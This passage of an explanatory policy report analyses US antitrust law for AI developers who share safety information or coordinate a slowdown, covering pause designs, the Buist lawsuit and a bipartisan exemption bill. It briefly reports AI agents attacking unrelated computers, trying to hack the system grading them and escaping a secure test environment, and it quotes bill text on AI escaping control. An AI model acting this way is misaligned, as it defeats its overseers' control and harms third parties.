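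It is unclear whether companies shared more because of the Act. According to Just Security, the Act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal. The article gives no figures for sharing before and after. Even a large increase would be hard to attribute to the antitrust exemption, because cyberattacks were becoming more common and the Act also protected companies from some other kinds of lawsuit. This history is better evidence that Congress can write a narrow exemption than that an exemption leads companies to share more.

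The Act covers only some AI risks. A warning that someone has stolen a password to copy a developer's model files looks like ordinary cyber-threat information. Whether the Act covers a jailbreak is less clear, and it probably doesn't cover a finding that a model can help design a pathogen. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but he would prefer an explicit provision. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would apply a similar approach to AI security risks.

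The exemption is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A permanent channel between AI developers would need more reliable legal protection, or its members would have to reconsider their legal risk whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

### Which legal route suits which activity?

The table compares what each route offers, how long it takes and what it doesn't cover. The entries are predictions, because no court has yet applied these rules to safety cooperation between AI developers. The last row assumes the 2015 Act is in force.

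| Route | Warning of a vulnerability | Joint testing | Shared test standards | Pooled safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Low risk under the rule of reason. No wait. Treble damages if a court disagrees. | Low risk for released models. No wait. Tests before release may reveal business plans. | Rule of reason. No wait. A rival that the standard shuts out can sue. | Rule of reason. No wait. Treble damages if the companies lose. |
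| Business review letter | Shows whether the Justice Department intends to sue. Often months, so useful only for a standing channel. Private and state suits remain. | Same assurance for a described set of tests. Often months. A changed plan may need a new letter. | Same assurance for a described process. Often months. Excluded rivals can still sue. | Same assurance for a described project. Often months. Private and state suits remain. |
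| National Cooperative Research Act | Single damages if a registered venture shares it as research. About a month after filing. Casual contact remains outside. | Single damages for experiments and prototype tests. About a month. Agreements about release remain outside. | Single damages for the standards body. About a month. The competing companies involved usually get no such limit. | Single damages, and the best fit. About a month. Members' separate research usually remains outside. |
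| Section 708 | Antitrust defence. Eight to 11 months to a first plan in recent cases. An official must attend meetings, so quick calls are difficult. | Same defence. Eight to 11 months. Covers only tests within the approved plan. | Same defence. Eight to 11 months. Routine standards may not meet the national defence test. | Same defence. Eight to 11 months. Officials can change or end the agreement. |
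| Cybersecurity-style exemption | No antitrust violation. No wait for a cyber threat. Biological and other risks need a new law. | Probably covers tests that help a company meet a cyber threat. No wait. Other tests need a new law. | Covers threat information used to write a standard. No wait. An agreement to require the standard may not qualify. | Covers work on cyber defences. No wait. General safety research needs a new law. |

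Legal routes that require paperwork first are of little use to a company that has just found a dangerous flaw. It can instead rely on the rule of reason, or on the 2015 Act if the flaw is a cyber threat. The slower routes are more useful for arrangements that companies set up in advance.

Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could meet the **National Cooperative Research Act**'s definition of a joint venture. Just Security replies that the Act's filing process will generally not be available, because fast-moving research does not suit formal contracts. That objection is fair for a telephone call between two researchers, but weaker for a standing arrangement like the Forum's, which already has a written agreement. In the filing, members could describe the kinds of information they exchange and keep individual warnings confidential.

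The months-long wait for a business review letter is also less of a problem if companies ask before they have a warning to share. The pump makers of 1985 asked about a whole project, and AI developers could ask about a procedure for future warnings. The request might describe who can send a warning, which details they must remove and who keeps the records. The Justice Department can also act quickly when it wants to, as it did for medical distributors in the first weeks of the pandemic. Customers could still sue, but they would struggle to show a loss from an exchange that only helped companies repair their products.

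Section 708 offers stronger protection, and models that can attack power grids or hospitals might well fall within the Act's broad definition of national defence. Government supervision could also reassure people who distrust a private exchange among the largest developers. But a developer would have to give the government records of its weaknesses, and Meserole testified that companies already worry that sensitive information they give to agencies will become public.

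### The agencies' 2026 inquiry

The Justice Department and the FTC asked in February 2026 what new collaboration guidelines should cover. In its notice, the Justice Department suggested subjects such as joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing. Several respondents added AI safety.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, which also favours free markets, proposed that the agencies normally judge joint safety testing under the rule of reason and create safe harbours where appropriate. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) separately called for clearer protections for companies that share risk information.

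The proposals differ in how useful they would be for urgent warnings. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommended broader safe harbors for information that is anonymous, combined from several companies or old enough. Those conditions make sense for prices, because competitors can use recent, detailed figures to coordinate, but they do not suit jailbreak warnings, which are useful only if they are recent and specific.

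The venture capital firm a16z (2026) proposed safe harbors for evaluating AI models and sharing information about misuse, while the agencies would remain highly suspicious of exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans. As an investor in startups, a16z has an interest in keeping the largest developers from coordinating. Distinguishing exchanges by subject is still sensible, and the smog case supports it. Testing a rival's unreleased model would be the hardest activity to classify, because the test reveals part of the rival's plans.

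The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. In mid-November, the Chamber's panel was still discussing guidance on AI cooperation as something the agencies might offer.

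## Could AI developers lawfully agree to slow down together?

Under present American law, AI developers probably cannot bind one another to slow down. A court could treat such an agreement as an output restriction and condemn it without considering the reasons for it. Each developer can lawfully slow down on its own, but it risks losing customers to rivals that carry on. A bill in Congress would protect some coordinated delays, and a law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Neither appears to have passed by early December 2026, and President Trump has rejected the idea of a slowdown.

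### Why a developer would not stop alone

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. At that rate, a developer that stopped work for six months would return to find its rivals' models completing tasks almost three times as long as its own models could. It would have lost business, and its rivals would have built the models it was worried about.

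Anthropic made a similar argument in a 2026 essay about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

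A public appeal without an agreement has already failed once. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks researchers could not have used a pause in 2023 well anyway, because the models of that time were too weak to teach them much about controlling stronger ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

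An agreement would reassure each company that the others had stopped too. But it would also be a promise among direct competitors to develop or release products later than they otherwise would, which restricts output even if work never stops completely. Amodei stresses that "pacing" would only make companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training or technical progress. Customers might lose less from this than from a full pause, but the companies would still have agreed to improve their products more slowly.

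### Three designs for a pause

The most developed proposal comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
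5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme has set in advance.

The legal risk depends mainly on how the third step works. Suppose a developer discovers in March that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Two rivals are training similar models that have not yet failed a test.

Under **voluntary pausing**, the first developer stops and announces why. Each rival then decides what to do, under pressure from the public. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because nobody has agreed to anything. But either rival can carry on and take the first developer's customers. The developers would also have to be careful about what they said to each other in private, since an unwritten understanding counts as an agreement.

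Under a formal agreement, all three companies have promised in advance to stop if any one of them reports a failure. The other two must therefore stop in March, even though their own models have passed every test so far. Felstead warns that a court might see this as a "naked" output restriction, one that serves no joint product or project, and hold it per se illegal.

The developers could reply that a court should apply the rule of reason because the pause supports a real joint project, the safety research in the fourth step. This argument might succeed if the research depends on the pause, for example because all three companies must lend it their staff and computers. It is weaker if the researchers could do the same work while the companies kept selling new models.

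Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to overcome *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. In the engineers' case, the Court assumed that buyers who can choose among rival offers get safer products, and the victims of an engineered pandemic have no such choice. But the justices were not persuaded in 1978, even though a collapsing bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer.

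Under **contracts with a common auditor**, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and tells the developers when to stop. Felstead considers this more defensible, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Courts can also infer an agreement among competitors from their separate contracts with a common partner, if each signed because it expected the others to sign. AI developers would find it hard to deny that they signed for this reason, since a company has little reason to accept such a contract unless its rivals do.

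The auditor's contracts would be legally safer if each allowed it to stop only the model that had failed the test. One company's failure would then no longer limit its rivals' output. But the company that failed first would fall behind, which would bring back much of the original problem.

### Why a credible pause is easier to prosecute

A company will pause development only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, so an agreement to pause needs terms that make cheating difficult. Those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrain competition.

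| Term | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | A company could otherwise change its mind when a rival looked weak | Competitors agreed to limit output |
| Trigger and conditions for resuming | Companies must know when to stop and when they may start again | What they held back, and for how long |
| Notification | Rivals cannot respond to a failed test that they have not heard about | Competitors exchanged information about unreleased products |
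| Verification | A company could otherwise train a new model in secret | Companies checked that everyone was keeping to the agreement |
| Penalty for cheating | The first company to restart could win many customers | No company was free to compete |

A vaguer pact would be harder to challenge in court, but also easier to break. If the companies said only that they hope to be careful and will keep talking, for example, each could decide that it was being careful enough with its own next model.

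Companies can adopt some of these terms separately. Amodei proposes that each developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would examine both the training process and the finished products, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Such a commitment carries little antitrust risk because letting in an evaluator does not restrict what a company sells. If the companies later agreed on a speed limit, the same evaluators could check that they were obeying it, and their reports would be evidence of how the agreement worked.

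### The statements of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an alarming incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

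Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit the embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support.

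He suggested that the government mediate the discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A waiver for conversations would be narrower than his plan requires. Companies could use it to discuss how fast each was moving, but it might not protect a limit they then agreed on.

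The heads of the other leading developers responded on the same day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only "Dario is right." Fortune reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed.

Two days later Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

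President Trump first dismissed the proposal as a gift to China, then on 14 September called it a "sick conspiracy". Grech recounts that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They are asking for treble damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

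Their theory is that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver, arguing that if Amodei thought the talks needed one, the companies knew they were coordinating, and that by going ahead without it they showed they meant to.

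Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not claim the companies' fears are fake. They do not need to, because a sincere safety motive would not make a per se illegal agreement lawful. They also do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs therefore accept much of the case for caution but object to the companies being in charge of it.

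Anyone alleging an illegal agreement may find it hardest to prove that the companies agreed about speed. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and competitors can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The firmest commitments made on 12 September were to admit evaluators, which would not by itself delay any product. Amodei also presented the limits on progress as something to work out later with the government's help. A request for legal permission can be evidence that a company has not yet acted, just as easily as evidence that it knows it is breaking the law.

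Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were in contact before the essay appeared. Discussions of evaluators or safety tests would not prove an agreement to slow down, but discussions of release dates would be much stronger evidence of one. The plaintiffs had no internal documents, witnesses or meeting minutes when they sued, but they could demand such evidence if the judge lets the case proceed. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the claim against that company looks weaker than the others.

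The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. A subscription can hardly have lost value within six days because of a slowdown that nobody had described in detail. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and how much more those models would have been worth to subscribers. They could more plausibly seek a court order to prevent future harm.

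No judge appears to have ruled on any of this by early December. The suit may already have made companies more careful about what they say in public, and it could complicate even a decision that one company makes alone. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to stop, but the plaintiffs could try to present any such pause as OpenAI carrying out an agreement.

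### The bill to permit coordinated delays

Two months before the lawsuit, the U.S. Congress began considering an exemption that would cover some slowdowns. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. A Republican and a Democrat also introduced it in the House. The bill would protect agreements to delay or limit AI to reduce certain AI security risks, as well as exchanges of information or assistance about those risks.

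The bill covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft or distillation for example, or be developed or used by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health;
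- escape much of the control of the people or authorities responsible for overseeing it or shutting it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these results;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The last two categories matter because a danger may arise while a company is still training a model. The bill would protect agreements about development, training and testing as well as release. Amodei also worries about serious economic disruption, but the exemption would not let companies agree to delay a model on the grounds that it might put many people out of work.

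#### How a coordinated delay would work

Suppose three developers want to hold back for 90 days any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Before they start, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that identifies the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and there is no waiting period, so they could send the notice on Monday and begin the delay on Tuesday.

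A plan to improve all models more slowly would be harder to fit into such a notice. The companies might identify self-improving AI as the risk, but they would also have to explain what they were restricting. A limit on using AI to design new models would be easier to describe than a general promise to take more care.

If a customer sued, the companies would have to show that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes, so a delay that happens to save money on computing could still qualify. The defence would be at risk if emails showed that sales executives had pressed for the delay to protect the price of an older model.

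A company that receives information or assistance from a rival must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it could show a rival's test results to its safety team but not to the staff who plan new products.

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The government could also get one against companies acting in good faith by showing that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if the three developers' pause would let a Chinese company take the lead with a more dangerous model, the court could stop the pause, though the companies would not owe damages for having tried it.

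That provision would give the present administration a strong position, because Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. The Frontier Model Forum's director put the American lead at four to six months, so a six-month pause by every American developer could eliminate it. The lead would shrink less if foreign developers depend heavily on copying American models, because a pause would leave them with less to copy. A court would have to judge the effect on the lead from uncertain estimates, probably while the pause was under way.

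#### How tight are the safeguards?

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes a narrow safe harbor that explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The bill's text is less strict, because its list of prohibited conduct limits the protection for sharing information but not the separate protection for coordinated delays.

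The exemption probably would not allow price-fixing, because an agreement on prices neither delays nor limits AI in the sense the bill requires. A boycott is a harder case. If three developers agree to keep their newest models from a group of customers who might copy them, they are limiting the release of AI but also refusing to deal with those customers. They could argue that the exemption covers this if they gave notice and acted only to reduce a covered risk.

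The public might not learn of a delay, because the bill exempts the notices from disclosure. The department could use the notices only when seeking an injunction. Secrecy makes sense if a notice describes how to misuse a model, but customers and smaller rivals might then not know why a product was late. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require the companies to let other developers join their agreement. By comparison, section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires official approval, a federal employee at meetings and renewal after five years.

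#### The attempt to add it to the defence bill

Schiff and Banks had submitted an earlier version on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which meant that senators did not vote on it then but could consider it later (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment covered similar risks, but for delays it protected only the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate them. The bill introduced ten days later also protects the agreement to delay.

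Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. By 17 September, Gold was writing that they had "sought" to add it, which suggests that it was dropped during the negotiations. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking its panel of antitrust experts whether joint slowdowns needed special protection. Congress could reconsider the exemption in the separate bill or in another defence bill.

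### Should companies get permission?

The supporters' best examples involve delays much shorter than the one or two years Amodei has in mind. One example is a limited release. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks, it gave access only to trusted partners, who used the model to improve their defences. Limiting access also made the model harder to copy. But if a rival releases a similar model to everyone, a foreign developer can copy that one instead. Just Security argues that limited releases might therefore work only if companies coordinate them, and that such an agreement could look like an illegal output restriction.

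Government testing raises a similar difficulty. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give officials 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to give them 90 days, but each might refuse to wait alone. An agreement would solve this, but according to Just Security, antitrust fears would probably prevent one. This is a good argument for protecting a short delay with a definite purpose. It supports an exemption with no time limit less strongly.

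The bill's supporters include Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Support for a slowdown may be weaker than their endorsements suggest, because the announcement that quotes them is mainly about Chinese espionage and does not mention delays. Google praised the prospect of sharing threat intelligence and working on common standards, which is very different from asking to release its models later.

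Officials have been more suspicious. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported that in October the administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors.

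The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson implies, because a company might want Congress to set safety rules and want to coordinate with its rivals until then. But the suspicion is reasonable, because a sincere company and a selfish one could ask for the same exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead.

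A private pact would not by itself shut out smaller rivals. A startup that had not signed could keep improving its models while the leaders waited, and might win some of their customers. But the leaders would be protected from smaller competitors if they also persuaded the government to impose their standards on everyone, and only large companies could afford to comply. Officials should therefore consider the antitrust exemption and the proposed regulations together. They could reduce the risk to smaller developers by letting any developer join the pact and by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

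In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still think companies and officials can hold safety talks, and they propose a way to structure those talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Felstead also opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers, but he wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

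Guidance would be useful for limited arrangements, such as a shared auditor that can stop only a model that fails its audit. It would be much less useful for a formal pause, because subscribers could still sue, and *Buist* shows how quickly they may do so. A company's lawyers would have to warn it about treble damages, especially if millions of subscribers could claim a share.

Critics such as Karpf question whether the industry should police itself and want regulation to change what companies gain from racing. Binding rules would answer several objections to a private pact, because they would apply to companies that did not want to join and elected officials could decide how much progress to give up for safety. Altman has also said he would welcome consistent federal requirements, so companies and their critics may disagree less about whether rules are needed than about what companies should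 do until they exist.

### Could section 708 or a legal mandate cover a slowdown?

The government could probably use section 708 to allow some slowdowns. There is a good argument, for example, that a pause on models that can attack power grids would meet the Act's broad definition of national defence. The section is not limited to agreements that increase supply, and the lenders' agreement of 1951, made under an earlier version of the section, restricted loans.

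A slowdown would still be an unusual use of the Act. The President would first have to find a possible threat to national defence, which Trump is unlikely to do after calling the idea a conspiracy. The Attorney General should also reject a pause if the companies could reduce the danger with less harm to competition, for example by sharing a safeguard.

The procedure is also slow compared with AI development. The pandemic and nuclear fuel agreements each took 8 to 11 months to produce a first plan. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would be four to almost seven times as long by the end of that period. A pause designed for one generation of models might not take effect until companies had already built the next.

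Officials could avoid much of this delay by preparing an agreement in advance, as they do for military shipping. The agreement might describe a test, the models on which work would have to stop after a failure, and the official who could let work resume.

A **legal mandate** would go further, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, although he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Congress could require developers to stop when their models reach a specified level of danger, or let a regulator set limits after meeting each developer separately, as the FAA does with airlines at crowded airports.

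Congress would need to decide who runs the tests, how to catch secret training and what would allow work to resume. Anthropic has said that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. A bad threshold could stop harmless research or miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

A private agreement to slow down would also remain subject to foreign law, even if Congress exempted it from American antitrust law. AI developers that sell in Europe could face a case like the one against the German carmakers.

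A mandate would protect companies only for what it required. If the law required every developer to wait 30 days before releasing a model and the companies agreed among themselves to wait 90, the additional 60-day wait would still be the result of an agreement between competitors.
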